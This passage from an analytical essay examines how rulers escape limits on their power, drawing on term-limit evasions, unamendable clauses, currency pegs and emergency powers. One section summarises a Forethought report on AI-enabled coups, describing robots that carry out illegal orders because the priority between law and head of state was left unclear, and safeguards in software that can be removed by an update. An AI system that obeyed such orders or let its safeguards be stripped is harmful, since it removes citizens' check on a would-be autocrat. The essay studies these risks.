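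- With a weak court, the captains meet and hear each other's complaints. If the leader cheats one of them, they all refuse to fight for him next time. This works against rivals with up to about 16 captains, but against 30 the punishment comes too late, because the leader still gets his 360.
- With a strong court, the captains can remove him as soon as he cheats. Cheating is then worth nothing and keeping his word is worth 100. He can raise a force against rivals with up to about 38 captains.

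Myerson concludes that a leader who wants power should accept a court that can depose him, because otherwise he won't get the support he needs to win. This explains why a ruler might accept, out of self-interest, a limit he could have refused. The timing of punishment also matters a lot. The weak court and the strong court punish the same offence, but only the strong one acts before the leader has collected most of his gain.

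Since Myerson's captains bring military units, their court amounts to a veto over force. It protects the captains, but not necessarily anyone else. Myerson says the essential contract in his model is between the leader and his active supporters, not the population. A junta can keep every promise to its colonels and still shoot at crowds. Such a court protects the judge's key only if the officers object to removing it, on principle or because they fear what an unrestrained president might do to them.

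Officers must also guess what other officers will do. In Myerson's example, nobody would follow a leader with fewer than about six other supporters, even if he could be trusted to share out all the revenue, because he would probably lose. A president can therefore lose her army quickly once officers start to think others are withdrawing their support.

### Seoul, December 2024

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it, so Yoon could keep it in force only if fewer than 151 of the 300 members voted to end it. Special forces flew in by helicopter, broke windows and entered the main building, while staff piled furniture against the doors. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190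 members present voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

Kwak Jong-geun, the general in charge of the special forces, told a parliamentary committee a week later that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to break down the door and bring out the people inside. Kwak discussed firing blanks or cutting the electricity with the commander at the scene, but the commander objected and Kwak told him to go no further. Kwak said he feared that too many people would be hurt and that his soldiers would end up as criminals. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, of the Capital Defense Command, testified in the Constitutional Court that a superior had told him to bring the lawmakers out, but that he had instead told a follow-up unit to wait before crossing a bridge on the way to the Assembly.

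Yoon denied ordering the removal of lawmakers, but the Constitutional Court found that he had. The court removed him from office on April 4, 2025, and said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. Yoon also stood trial for insurrection.

This fell short of a mutiny, since the soldiers got into the helicopters and other troops entered the offices of the election commission. Kwak faced prosecution, so he had a reason to stress his reluctance, but the court reached a similar view of how the troops behaved. The plan depended on someone breaking into the chamber and dragging people out, and the officers nearest the door wouldn't do it.

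The episode fits Weingast's argument fairly well. Under the constitution, everyone could apply the same simple test, a majority vote, and officers could expect courts and colleagues to judge them by it. The episode fits Myerson's argument less neatly, since no council of generals met to depose Yoon. Kwak was concerned instead about what would happen later to the men who obeyed.

### Replacing the soldiers

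In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. If AI systems and robots do that work and obey one person, she no longer needs other people's consent.

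They don't expect AI systems to be blindly loyal to leaders by default, and they think armed forces will be cautious and will face pressure to make their systems follow the law. But they worry that a crisis will rush deployment. In one of their scenarios, a government under military threat buys robots to replace soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. A coup wouldn't require automating the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

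The same change would weaken the other forms of punishment. A strike hurts a government less if machines can do the strikers' jobs. Taxpayers have less to bargain with if machines produce most of the revenue. Edward I turned on one group of lenders after he had found another, and a president with automated forces could likewise replace the people who could once refuse her. She would also have no reason to accept Myerson's court, because she could use drones without promising them anything.

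One objection is that soldiers are a poor safeguard, since armies have often fired on their own citizens. A machine designed to refuse unlawful orders might do so more consistently than a frightened conscript, and this is the idea behind proposals to build such rules into AI systems. But a refusal written into software can be removed with an update, and Yoon had no comparable way to change Kwak's mind. Forethought adds that legality is often unclear during a constitutional crisis, and that people may hesitate to let a weapon decide whether its commander is breaking the law.

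Machines such as drones still need people to repair them, fuel them and choose their targets, and any of these people could refuse to help. But automation lets the president rely on fewer people, whom she can choose more carefully and bribe more cheaply. She may be able to find 50 loyal technicians in a country where she could not find 5,000 loyal soldiers.

The argument depends most on what AI can do. Forethought assumes systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, as well as robots that can fully replace soldiers. In April 2025 it described these capabilities as far beyond existing AI, but noted that many researchers thought they were plausible within five or ten years.

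By December 2026, AI had come much closer to matching the intellectual abilities on that list than the physical ones. No army had replaced its infantry with machines that could search a parliament building and carry people out of it.

But a president may need less than that. Yoon's troops had to remove lawmakers because the lawmakers had got in, some by climbing over the fence. Armed drones with orders to shoot anyone who approached might have kept them away, and those drones would only have to obey, not be more intelligent than a human expert. Ruling a hostile country for years afterwards takes police, administrators and a working economy, so Forethought's demanding assumptions about AI are much more necessary for that than for the first night.

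For the removal model, this means L falls as automation advances. If drones replace enough soldiers that officers, strikers and courts can impose a penalty of 4 on the president instead of 10, while q stays at 0.5 and C at 2, the threshold drops from 7 to 4. If her gain from removing the lock exceeds 4 in 12% of years, the lock has about an 8% chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 36% before. A president with drones would also no longer have to find officers willing to carry out the attack after removing the lock, so citizens would depend on the lock most when the penalty for removing it was lowest.

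## How often rulers escape term limits and entrenched clauses

The removal model's probabilities were made up, but presidential term limits provide real evidence of what happens when a ruler wants a limit gone. A term limit legally restricts one person, who usually commands the army. Anyone can tell whether a president has broken it by counting terms. The date when a president will be tempted to break it is also known years ahead, so researchers can check what each president did as that date approached.

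Gerardo Machado of Cuba is a clear case of time inconsistency. He ran for president in 1924 on a pledge to serve one term, and in July 1927 he told colleagues that accepting re-election would dishonour him. In 1928, after a hand-picked assembly had revised the constitution, he won a second term, of six years instead of four. Opponents, angered largely by this, drove him out in 1933. *Term-limit evasions and the non-compliance cycle* (Elkins 2021) traces such reversals back to Simón Bolívar, who insisted on term limits until he held power and then argued that Bolivia's president should serve for life.

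### Sixty attempts in 234 expired terms

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) provides the fullest recent count. It covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries that had presidential term limits at some point after 2000, with one entry per expiry date. A president who won extra time and then reached the new deadline therefore appears twice, as Álvaro Uribe of Colombia does for 2006 and 2010. The count excludes terms that had not run out by August 2018, even where the outcome looked settled, as it did for Xi Jinping in China.

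It is easy to tell when a president has stayed past his term, but failed attempts are harder to identify, because presidents often float the idea and drop it. Versteeg and colleagues counted any formal step, such as starting an amendment or bringing a court case, as an attempt. For informal proposals, they asked whether the president took concrete steps and whether the proposal caused unrest. They counted Frederick Chiluba of Zambia, who, after a campaign of intimidation, withdrew his support for an amendment the day before it was due in parliament. They didn't count Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina, because she never acted on her supporters' suggestion of a third term, although it brought crowds into the streets.

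They found 60 attempts, 40 of which succeeded. The essay puts the share of incumbents who tried at about a third, but 60 out of 234 is 26%. It puts the share at about half without the strongest democracies, which fits the counts only if those democracies supplied nearly half of the expired terms. Six of the 60 attempts were meant to help a past or future president instead of the incumbent.

| Main strategy | Attempts | Share of attempts | Successes |
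|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 67% | 25 |
| Having a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 10% | 5 |
| Installing a successor the president can control | 6 | 10% | 2 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 8% | 5 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 5% | 3 |
| All | 60 | 100% | 40 |

Success here means getting past the legal obstacle, even if the ruler then loses power. Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal, for example, persuaded the Constitutional Council that his first term didn't count under a newer constitution, then lost the 2012 election, partly because voters resented the manoeuvre.

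### Changing the rule instead of breaking it

None of the 60 attempts involved ignoring the constitution outright, which seems to be new. *On the Evasion of Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins 2011), which covers 1789 to 2006, lists nine cases of leaders who disregarded the limit, the latest in 1993.

Versteeg and colleagues think the clarity of the rule explains the change. Most modern autocrats came to office through elections and want to look law-abiding. Leaders who had first won power democratically made 46 of the 60 attempts. Such a leader can violate a vague clause and deny it, but can't deny having served longer than a term limit allows. China's government routinely violates the free speech clause in its constitution and has never amended it. But when Xi wanted to stay past ten years, the party had the constitution changed, and 2,958 of 2,964 legislators voted for the package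 of amendments.

A clear limit on drones might have the same effect. A president who wanted to be rid of the judge's key would probably get a legislature or a court to declare that it was no longer required, rather than have her engineers break in secretly. The engineers would then be following the law when they wrote the update to remove it.

Presidents often choose amendment because it gives them the firmest legal ground. In 16 of the 40 amendment attempts, the president proposed abolishing term limits, and all 16 succeeded. In another 15, he asked for only one more term or so, and 11 of those failed. The smaller request is surely no less acceptable in itself, and Versteeg and colleagues infer that presidents who are sure of winning ask for abolition, while those with doubts ask for less.

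Tajikistan's limit was part of a peace settlement, like the promise to the armed opposition in the drone example. The 1997 agreement that ended the country's civil war limited the president to a single seven-year term, so that the Islamist opposition would have a chance at the office. The opposition made peace partly in return for this limit. About six years later, in 2003, President Emomali Rahmon held a referendum that allowed him two more seven-year terms. In 2016, four years before those were due to run out, another referendum removed the limit altogether.

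A president who wants to restart the count of his terms needs a new constitution. He then argues that its two-term limit applies only from the day it takes effect, so his earlier years don't count. Bolivian courts accepted this argument in 2013, although Evo Morales had reportedly promised during the drafting that he wouldn't run again in 2014. The argument has never failed in court, but presidents can't often use it, because a constituent assembly can rewrite everything, including the parts the president likes. Robert Mugabe called for a new constitution in Zimbabwe and got one that limited presidential terms for the first time.

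Installing a successor is easy to arrange but usually goes wrong. Vladimir Putin succeeded in 2008 with Dmitry Medvedev, who held the Russian presidency for four years and then gave it back. Daniel arap Moi of Kenya tried the same in 2002 with Uhuru Kenyatta, who was young and inexperienced. Senior politicians whom Moi had passed over left the party, joined the opposition and beat Kenyatta in the election.

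Putin's plan also depended on a rule that banned only a third consecutive term. Dixon and Landau, writing in the *Hastings Law Journal*, see such limits as an answer to the "end-game problem", in which a president who faces a permanent exit has little reason to leave peacefully. In the removal model, the hope of returning lowers B, the gain from removing the limit now. But a president who expects to return also has every reason to choose a weak successor, as Russia shows.

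### What stopped the failures

Fifteen of the 20 failures were attempts to amend the constitution, and in 12 of those the president met unexpected resistance. Four of these presidents backed down quickly. The other eight pressed on, often by harassing their opponents, and set off serious unrest.

In Malawi, President Bakili Muluzi tried to abolish the presidential term limit. He bribed politicians, banned some public gatherings and used his party's youth militia to frighten people, but in July 2002 the amendment fell three votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Eight members of his own party had campaigned and voted against it, enough to defeat it. He then proposed allowing a single extra term, which should have been easier to pass. By then churches, students, business leaders and foreign donors had joined the opposition, and the bill never got out of committee.

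In 2014, Blaise Compaoré had ruled Burkina Faso for 27 years and seemed to have the votes in parliament to change the constitution so he could run again. Tens of thousands of people protested, some burned the parliament building, and the army forced him to resign. In 2017, Paraguay's Senate approved an amendment that would have let President Horacio Cartes run for re-election. Protesters set fire to part of Congress, and Cartes later gave up his candidacy.

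Experienced politicians misjudge their chances because people under an authoritarian government hide what they think, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. A president who hears only praise will underestimate q, the chance that someone punishes him in time, until a small protest shows everyone how many others share their view. An amendment is also a public event with a date and a place, so opponents can organise around it. A president who goes to court avoids much of this because he only has to persuade a few judges.

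Resistance doesn't always stop a ruler from escaping term limits. In Cameroon in 2008, protests against Paul Biya's amendment turned into riots. His forces killed dozens of people, and he stayed in power. In Burundi in 2015, the Constitutional Court allowed Pierre Nkurunziza a third term after its vice president had fled the country, citing death threats. Nkurunziza survived protests and an attempted coup. These cases differ from Burkina Faso largely in whether soldiers would fight for the president, which also mattered in Seoul.

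Courts did much less to stop presidents, and often helped them. Versteeg and colleagues found that courts played some part in 30% of the successful evasions, for instance by accepting that an earlier term didn't count toward the limit. In 2009, Nicaragua's Supreme Court ruled that the term limit violated the right to take part in politics on equal terms, because legislators had no such limit. It also ruled that the limit would cause President Daniel Ortega's "political death". In *Abusive Judicial Review*, Landau and Dixon use rulings that remove term limits as one example of courts deliberately attacking the core of electoral democracy.

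The essay describes Colombia's Constitutional Court as the only court to have halted an evasion, but its own cases suggest that this is slightly too strong. In Guatemala, President Álvaro Colom and his wife Sandra Torres divorced in 2011 so that she could run to succeed him, because the constitution bars close relatives of the incumbent, but the Supreme Court kept her off the ballot. In 2018 the Caribbean Court of Justice, which is Guyana's highest court of appeal, overturned a ruling that would have let a former president run again. That court sits outside Guyana and serves several countries, so it was an outside enforcer that no president of Guyana could have packed alone.

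Strong parties can also refuse to let a president escape term limits. Amendments failed in Zambia and Nigeria because the president's own party turned against him. Politicians who hope to become president have a direct interest in the incumbent leaving on time, much as Myerson's captains have an interest in a leader who pays what he owes.

### Why the rates differ

Presidents who try to evade term limits succeed two thirds of the time, but only 40 of the 234 expired terms, or 17%, ended in a successful evasion. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins called term limits "surprisingly effective" because so many leaders leave office.

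Selection inflates the two-thirds figure, since presidents who expect to fail mostly don't try. Suppose 50 presidents want to stay in office. Half are strong, each with a two-in-three chance of succeeding, and half are weak, each with a one-in-ten chance. If only the strong ones try, the observed success rate is 67%. If all 50 tried, it would be about 38%. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to overstay but didn't try because he knew he would fail. The limit was effective in his case, and he is rightly counted in the data as a president who made no attempt.

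Selection also makes term limits look more effective than they are, because some presidents leave for unrelated reasons. They may be tired, ill or unpopular, or they may believe in handing over power. In the model, a limit survives when B is low or when C + qL is high, and we can't tell which from the record of departures. Versteeg and colleagues say that nobody has yet estimated how much term limits themselves cause presidents to leave.

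Period and definition matter too. Elkins compared the dates on which Latin American leaders left office with the constitution in force when each of them first took power, going back to the nineteenth century. He found 41 overstays:

- In 13, the leader changed the term limit, seven times through a new constitution and six times through an amendment.
- In 14, the leader brought in a new constitution that left the limit alone, probably so that he could restart the count.
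- The remaining 14 had no connection to any change in the written constitution.

That last third seems to conflict with the finding that nobody now ignores the constitution. Some of the leaders in it may have relied on a court or an emergency decree, which Elkins did not examine, and others ruled at a time when a general could stay in office without justifying it. His method also misses rulers who never accepted a limit. His list has no overstays for the Dominican Republic, although Rafael Trujillo dominated it for 30 years, because none of Trujillo's constitutions limited his terms.

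The rules for amending a constitution also affect which rulers try to amend it. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) examines how legislative voting rules affect compliance in countries that democratized in the wave that began in the 1970s. It distinguishes joint voting, where the two chambers of a legislature vote together, from split voting, where they vote separately. Suppose an amendment to lift a term limit needs a two-thirds vote, and the president controls 160 of 200 deputies but only 15 of 50 senators. In a joint vote he has 175 of 250, or 70%, and wins. In a split vote the Senate blocks him. A president who expects to lose a split vote may never propose the amendment, and he will then look like one who respects the limit.

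Designers of limits tend to forget that a high amendment threshold protects whatever rule is in force, including the absence of a limit. Togo required four fifths of its legislature to amend the constitution, or two thirds followed by a referendum. After Togo removed its term limit, the same threshold obstructed people who wanted to restore it.

### Three cases since the count ended

Macky Sall, who beat Wade in Senegal's 2012 election, had campaigned on respect for term limits. In February 2024, he postponed the election for his successor three weeks before it was due. Parliament then moved it to December, which would have kept him in office for months after his term ended. Protests followed, and the Constitutional Council struck down the delay within two weeks. An opposition candidate won the election in March, and Sall left on time. A court did prevent an overstay here, but it ruled amid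 protests, and Sall had already said he wouldn't run again.

Faure Gnassingbé of Togo escaped term limits in a way that doesn't fit neatly into any of the five strategies. A new constitution in 2024 made the presidency largely ceremonial and moved its powers to a "president of the council of ministers", whom parliament chooses and who has no term limit. Gnassingbé took that office in May 2025. Putin had also changed offices in 2008, but the main powers formally stayed with the presidency, and he needed Medvedev to cooperate. Rulers can use a move like Gnassingbé's to get around a limit on one office or one named weapons system.

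Donald Trump has talked about a third term since 2018, although the Twenty-Second Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Versteeg and colleagues did not count his early jokes as an attempt to escape the limit. He wore a "Trump 2028" hat at a dinner in July 2026, and in August he called the law "very strong" but left the question open (Roll Call, *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked*, 2026). As of that month, he had announced neither a candidacy nor a legal strategy for staying past January 2029 (El Imparcial, *Trump descarta competir por un tercer mandato en 2028*, 2026). Before the November midterm elections, he said on a podcast that he would like to run again but that the amendment prevented it (Free Press Journal, *'I'd Love To Run Again If I Had Chance'*).

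None of this would count as an attempt under the coding rules, because he has taken no concrete step. Changing the amendment would need two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so trying to do so is very unlikely to succeed. Talking about it may still be useful to him. According to Roll Call, Franklin Roosevelt's hedging in 1940 held back other Democrats, and a president keeps more of his power through the end of his term if possible successors are afraid to organise. Others have proposed ways around the amendment's wording. The legal scholar Akhil Amar argued in 2008 that two politicians could alternate as president and vice president, which might keep one of them in power for up to 16 years.

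### Clauses that nobody may amend

Rulers most often escape term limits by amending the constitution, so some constitution-makers have made the limits unamendable. Elkins counts about twenty constitutions in Latin America and Africa that do this, many of them from the past two decades. He connects the idea with "militant democracy", a doctrine Karl Loewenstein developed in 1937 in response to fascism, which holds that a democracy may deny its enemies the legal means of destroying it. *Militant democracy and the pre-emptive constitution* (2022) therefore discusses these term limits together with bans on political parties. Elkins concludes that unamendable limits deter evasion but are "no silver bullet".

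Rulers have found three main ways around term limits and entrenched clauses. They can amend the clause that protects these provisions, replace the whole constitution, or have a court declare the protecting clause invalid.

#### Honduras: the court strikes the clause down

The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to one four-year term and banned any amendment to that limit. Anyone who proposed changing it could lose the right to hold public office for ten years. In 2009, President Manuel Zelaya planned a public vote on whether to call a constituent assembly. His opponents suspected that he wanted another term, which he denied. Congress and the courts forbade the vote, but he went ahead anyway. On the morning of the planned vote, soldiers seized him and flew him to Costa Rica.

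The limit had held, but this had involved a military coup. In April 2015 the constitutional chamber of Honduras's Supreme Court removed it. A former president and 15 members of Congress had argued that the limit violated freedom of expression and the right to take part in politics. The court agreed, reasoning that the people who drafted the constitution had to respect human rights treaties the country had ratified before 1982. It found no pressing social need for such a harsh limit. The incumbent, Juan Orlando Hernández, won a second term in 2017.

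The wording of Honduras's ban on re-election did not change between 2009 and 2015, but the judges interpreting it did. In December 2012 Congress, led by Hernández, dismissed four of the five members of the constitutional chamber in a vote before dawn. The politicians who had thought Zelaya's suspected plan for re-election justified removing him came from the same camp that later benefited from re-election.

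The argument from human rights has since lost much of its legal force. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the treaty the Honduran judges had relied on, advised that there is no human right to indefinite re-election. Bolivia's constitutional court had used a similar argument in 2017 to let Morales run again after he lost a referendum on the question. He resigned in 2019 amid protests over the election that followed. An outside court can correct a captured one, but Bolivia's court did not change its position until 2023, four years after the disputed election.

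#### El Salvador: the protecting clause goes first

El Salvador's constitution barred presidents from serving two terms in a row. Article 248 prohibited amendments on certain subjects, including alternation in the presidency. It required one legislature to approve any other amendment and the next to ratify it by a two-thirds vote, so voters could intervene in the election between them.

President Nayib Bukele's party won a large majority in 2021. The new Assembly dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber on its first day, May 1. Their replacements ruled in September that a sitting president could run again if he stepped aside six months before the new term. Bukele took leave from December 2023 and won about 85% of the vote the following February.

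In January 2025 the Assembly amended Article 248 so that three quarters of a single legislature could change the constitution without waiting for an election. On July 31 it used the new procedure, voting 57 to 3 to allow unlimited re-election, and ratified the change the same evening. The amendment also lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and moved the next election from 2029 to 2027.

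El Salvador's safeguard was mostly a delay, and the Assembly removed that delay first. Changing Article 248 still required the slow procedure, so the outgoing legislature approved the change in 2024 and the new one ratified it in 2025. The Assembly then made in one evening a change that should have taken years. A drafter can reduce this risk by making the protecting clause cover itself as well. Software can have the same gap if it protects the two-key rule against updates but lets the president's engineers update that protection.

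Bukele was also extremely popular, largely because of a crackdown on gangs, and many Salvadorans wanted him to stay. Anyone who agrees with Waldron that a people may change its mind will object less to the amendment than to the dismissal of the judges. But the old procedure was meant to test whether the people had changed their mind, by requiring an election between the proposal and the ratification.

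#### Niger: a new constitution

Niger's 1999 constitution limited presidents to two five-year terms and banned amendments to that limit. In May 2009, seven months before his second term ended, President Mamadou Tandja proposed a referendum to replace the constitution rather than amend it. The plan would give him three more years in office, during which a new constitution without the limit would take effect.

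The Constitutional Court ruled against Tandja, first in an advisory opinion and then formally. He dissolved parliament, dismissed the court, appointed new judges and announced that he would rule by decree. The opposition boycotted the referendum in August, and the government reported 90% in favour. Unions went on strike, West African governments suspended Niger from their regional bloc, and the United States and the European Union froze aid. Tandja did not back down, and in February 2010 soldiers overthrew him. By the end of that year Niger had a new constitution with the same two-term limit, which again could not be amended. A different group of soldiers suspended that constitution in 2023.

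#### Colombia and Germany: limits that held

Colombia's constitution has no unamendable clause, but the Constitutional Court ruled that the power to amend the constitution doesn't include the power to replace it with a different one, which it called "substitution". In 2005 the court let President Uribe's supporters add a second term because it found that checks and balances would survive. In February 2010 it blocked a referendum that Congress had approved on a third term. Seven of the nine judges found defects in the procedure, and five found that a third term would amount to substitution, a change only a constituent assembly could make.

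Uribe stepped down even though he was very popular, with an approval rating that one report had put at 90%. The court had left him a lawful way to stay, which was to call an assembly and draft a new constitution, but this was slow and uncertain enough to stop him. Timing may be part of the explanation, because the election was three months away and he could not have finished in time. He might also have lost control of the assembly.

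He had also left the judges in their posts. In Honduras, El Salvador and Niger, politicians replaced the judges who stood in their way, and the unamendable clause gave little protection afterwards. Four countries are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that an unamendable clause is about as hard to remove as the judges who interpret it. In the drone example, the judge's key would protect citizens only if the president could not easily replace the judge.

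Germany's Article 79(3) has lasted longer but has been tested less. The drafters of the Basic Law of 1949 remembered that Hitler had obtained his powers in 1933 through a law passed by a two-thirds majority. They therefore ruled out any amendment that would affect human dignity, democracy, the rule of law or the division of the country into federal states. The clause is still in force, but no German government has tried to abolish what it protects, and the Federal Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under it. In the removal model, B has stayed low for more than 75 years, so the clause's survival is weak evidence of how much pressure it could take.

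German lawyers mostly hold that Article 79(3) of the Basic Law also protects itself, which would block the route El Salvador took. The Basic Law can still be replaced, because under Article 146 it lapses on the day a new constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect.

### How long constitutions last

An unamendable clause can't outlive its constitution unless the next drafters copy it, and constitutions don't usually last long. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) estimates that half of the national constitutions written since 1789 are gone by about age 19, and that only about a fifth reach 50. If the risk were the same every year, a typical constitution would have about a 48% chance of lasting 20 years. The drone lock in the first version of the removal model had a 36% chance of lasting that long, so the model's invented numbers were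 not absurdly pessimistic.

Constitutions last longer, in their analysis, when they are easier to amend, when more groups took part in writing them and when they are more detailed. The finding about amendment is a problem for anyone who wants to entrench a limit, because a rule that nobody can change gives a determined president a reason to replace the whole constitution. Rafael Correa of Ecuador lacked the votes in Congress to amend the constitution, so he asked the public to approve a constituent assembly. The old constitution had no procedure for its own replacement, which made replacing it easier than amending it.

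Presidents who overstay are especially likely to replace constitutions. Elkins analysed 1,898 leaders around the world between 1875 and 2006. Among leaders with the same number of years in office, the odds of bringing in a new constitution were about four times as high for those who had overstayed. His estimates imply that a leader who spends ten years in power has about a 25% chance of presiding over a new constitution if they leave on time, and about a 59% chance if they overstay. The causation probably runs both ways, since leaders sometimes use a new constitution to overstay.

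Elkins also tested the reverse and found that countries that often replace their constitutions see more overstays, though he calls the effect modest. He describes a cycle. Citizens defend a constitution they know and respect, and getting to know one takes time, so a president who replaces it leaves his successors with a newer one that fewer people will defend. Venezuela has had 24 constitutions, and Hugo Chávez replaced one in 1999 without much difficulty when he could not amend it. Mexico has kept its 1917 constitution, and no president has broken its one-term limit.

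A constitution's age could be a sign of its strength rather than a cause, because countries where rulers obey the law will keep their constitutions longer anyway. But Elkins gives reasons to think that age itself helps. Judges and officials build up experience and precedents, people come to respect a text that has survived, and citizens who learn what their constitution says mostly learn it at school. He illustrates this last point with Tunisia's 2014 constitution, whose guarantee of equality between men and women would mean most to children who grew up with it. That constitution also had an unamendable limit of two presidential terms. President Kais Saied replaced the constitution in 2022, when children who had started school in 2014 were about 14.

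## What crises do to limits that states set themselves

A war or a bank run may give a president only days of warning, whereas she knows years ahead when her last term will end. In a crisis, even people who would normally defend a limit may agree that it must be lifted. Governments have suspended limits, reinterpreted them, kept them until they collapsed, and sometimes kept them successfully. Britain and Argentina offer a first comparison, since both promised to exchange their currency at a fixed price but only Britain had an accepted way to suspend the promise.

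### Britain suspends gold and returns to it

Before 1797, anyone with a Bank of England note could exchange it for gold at a fixed price. This limited the government's wartime borrowing, because a bank that has to pay out gold on demand can't safely print as many notes as the state would like to borrow. Early that year, rumours of a French invasion led people to demand gold from the banks. News that French troops had landed in Wales reached London on February 25, and the next day the Privy Council ordered the Bank to stop paying out gold. Parliament approved the suspension in an act meant to last about seven weeks. As Turner recounts in *Irish contributions nineteenth century monetary banking debates*, Parliament then repeatedly confirmed and reinforced the measure, which lasted until 1821.

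The Bank resumed payment at the old price of about £3.89 an ounce, although setting a higher price for gold would have been easier. In 1813 notes had been worth about 30% less in gold than their official value, so prices in general had to fall a long way, which hurt farmers and anyone in debt.

In *The gold standard as a rule* (1990), Bordo and Kydland explain why a government might accept this pain. They argue that before 1914 England, and to a lesser extent the United States, used gold to stop the authorities from changing their plans later. They call the gold standard a contingent rule because the authorities could abandon the fixed price of gold during a war, on the understanding that they would restore the original price once the emergency had passed.

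Someone who lent the government £100 in notes in 1813 gave up gold worth about £70 at the official price. If the government repaid him after 1821, he received notes worth the full £100 in gold. A lender who expects this will accept a lower interest rate during the war than one who expects to be repaid in permanently cheaper pounds. By 1819, when Parliament voted to resume paying gold for notes at the old price, the government had already borrowed the money and had a strong incentive to repay it in cheaper pounds. British governments could cite Parliament's decision the next time they needed to borrow.

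People living through the suspension could not be sure how it would end. In 1810 a parliamentary committee recommended resuming gold payments within two years, but the House of Commons voted the proposal down in 1811. Holders of government bonds gained a great deal from the eventual return to gold, though many landowners with mortgages lost.

Bordo and Kydland found that other countries often treated the gold standard more as a goal than as a rule. Even Britain, which returned to the old price again in 1925, after the First World War, left gold for good in 1931, when unemployment was high. One explanation is that by then the workers harmed by defending the price could vote.

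### Argentina builds a limit with no exit

In 1989 prices in Argentina rose by more than 3,000%. In March 1991 Congress passed a law that fixed the currency at 10,000 australes to the dollar, a step Sharma describes as a desperate measure in *The IMF and the Argentine Meltdown*. In January 1992 a new peso, worth one dollar, replaced the austral. The central bank had to back its pesos with foreign reserves, so it could no longer print money to cover the government's deficits. An evaluation for the IMF called the policy "enormously successful" at stabilising prices quickly.

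The Argentine law had no provision for suspending the peso's fixed rate against the dollar in an emergency and returning to it later. This probably helped at first, since few people would have trusted an Argentine government to use such a provision sparingly. Households and firms began to borrow and save in dollars. If the peso lost half its value, a family with wages in pesos and a mortgage in dollars would owe twice as many pesos. Every new dollar loan raised the cost of giving up the fixed rate, and the evaluation found that this cost had already become very large before the final crisis.

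Argentina entered a long recession in 1998, and Brazil, its biggest trading partner, devalued its currency the following January. Argentina could not devalue without ruining people who had debts in dollars. The IMF lent heavily to preserve Argentina's fixed exchange rate and increased the amount twice. The IMF's evaluators later concluded that stopping this support earlier would have left money to soften the inevitable costs of abandoning the fixed rate. In the second half of 2001, Argentina's Congress passed a law declaring bank deposits untouchable, and about three months later the government partly froze them.

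Argentina's government stopped paying part of its debt and gave up the fixed exchange rate in December 2001 and January 2002. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office, in *The Role of the IMF in Argentina, 1991-2002*, links these events with a collapse in output, high unemployment and political turmoil. President Fernando de la Rúa resigned during riots in which dozens of people died.

In the removal model, C deters a president only to the extent that she bears it herself. Much of the cost of ending Argentina's fixed rate fell on savers, debtors and workers. The threat of that cost helped keep the limit in place for almost eleven years, but because the cost was so high, the limit did enormous damage when it failed. An escape clause might have reduced the damage, but it might also have made the currency less credible from the start. Britain could rely on an unwritten understanding because its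 lenders had more reason to trust it.

### How governments use emergency clauses

The French landing of 1797 was an emergency that anyone could recognise, and the British government had not invented it. Constitutions often give governments more room to invent one. About nine in ten contain emergency provisions, which usually move power from the legislature and the courts to the executive and restrict civil rights. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2016.

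In *Emergencies* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether constitutional emergency provisions help governments deal with natural disasters. They found that, controlling for the severity of the disaster, more people died in countries whose constitutions give the executive more extra powers in an emergency. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found more harm to basic human rights where an emergency was easier to declare.

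This is a correlation, and countries that give their executives sweeping powers may differ in other ways that make disasters deadlier, such as having less competent officials. Still, the result is some evidence against the assumption that giving executives more power saves lives.

Governments also break the rules on declaring emergencies. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classified 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the constitution more often than democracies did. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of the legislature had to approve them, perhaps because governments in a hurry skip that approval. The lawful declarations are not evidence that constitutions restrained governments, because the rules may already have allowed what those governments wanted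 to do.

Emergency rules seem to have some effect on how governments behave. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018), Bjørnskov and Voigt found signs that constitutional constraints influence even military governments that took power in a coup.

These findings matter for the exemption that would let the president fire without the judge's key during a foreign attack. In the removal model, that exemption cut the yearly risk to the lock from 5% to 2%, but the model assumed she would never invent an attack to use it. If she invented one in 3% of years, the total risk would return to about 5%, the same as without the exemption.

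### An army that needs Parliament's permission

In March 1689 a regiment ordered to Holland mutinied at Ipswich and declared for James II, whom William had just replaced. English law gave officers little power to punish soldiers in peacetime, so Parliament passed the first Mutiny Act, which let military courts sentence mutineers and deserters to death. In British History Online's text of *An Act for punishing Officers or Soldiers who shall Mutiny or Desert*, Parliament first repeats that a peacetime army without its consent is illegal, then accepts that it needs an army "dureing this time of Danger". Parliament set the act to expire after about seven months.

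After that, the king had to keep asking Parliament to renew the law on military discipline. British History Online's *An Act for continuing several former Acts for punishing Officers and Soldiers*, from 1696–97, lists earlier renewals, the latest of which ran until April 10, 1697. If Parliament did nothing, the act expired. A military court could then no longer try a deserter, and an officer who had him shot could face trial for murder. The king could not prevent this by stalling, because he needed a new law.

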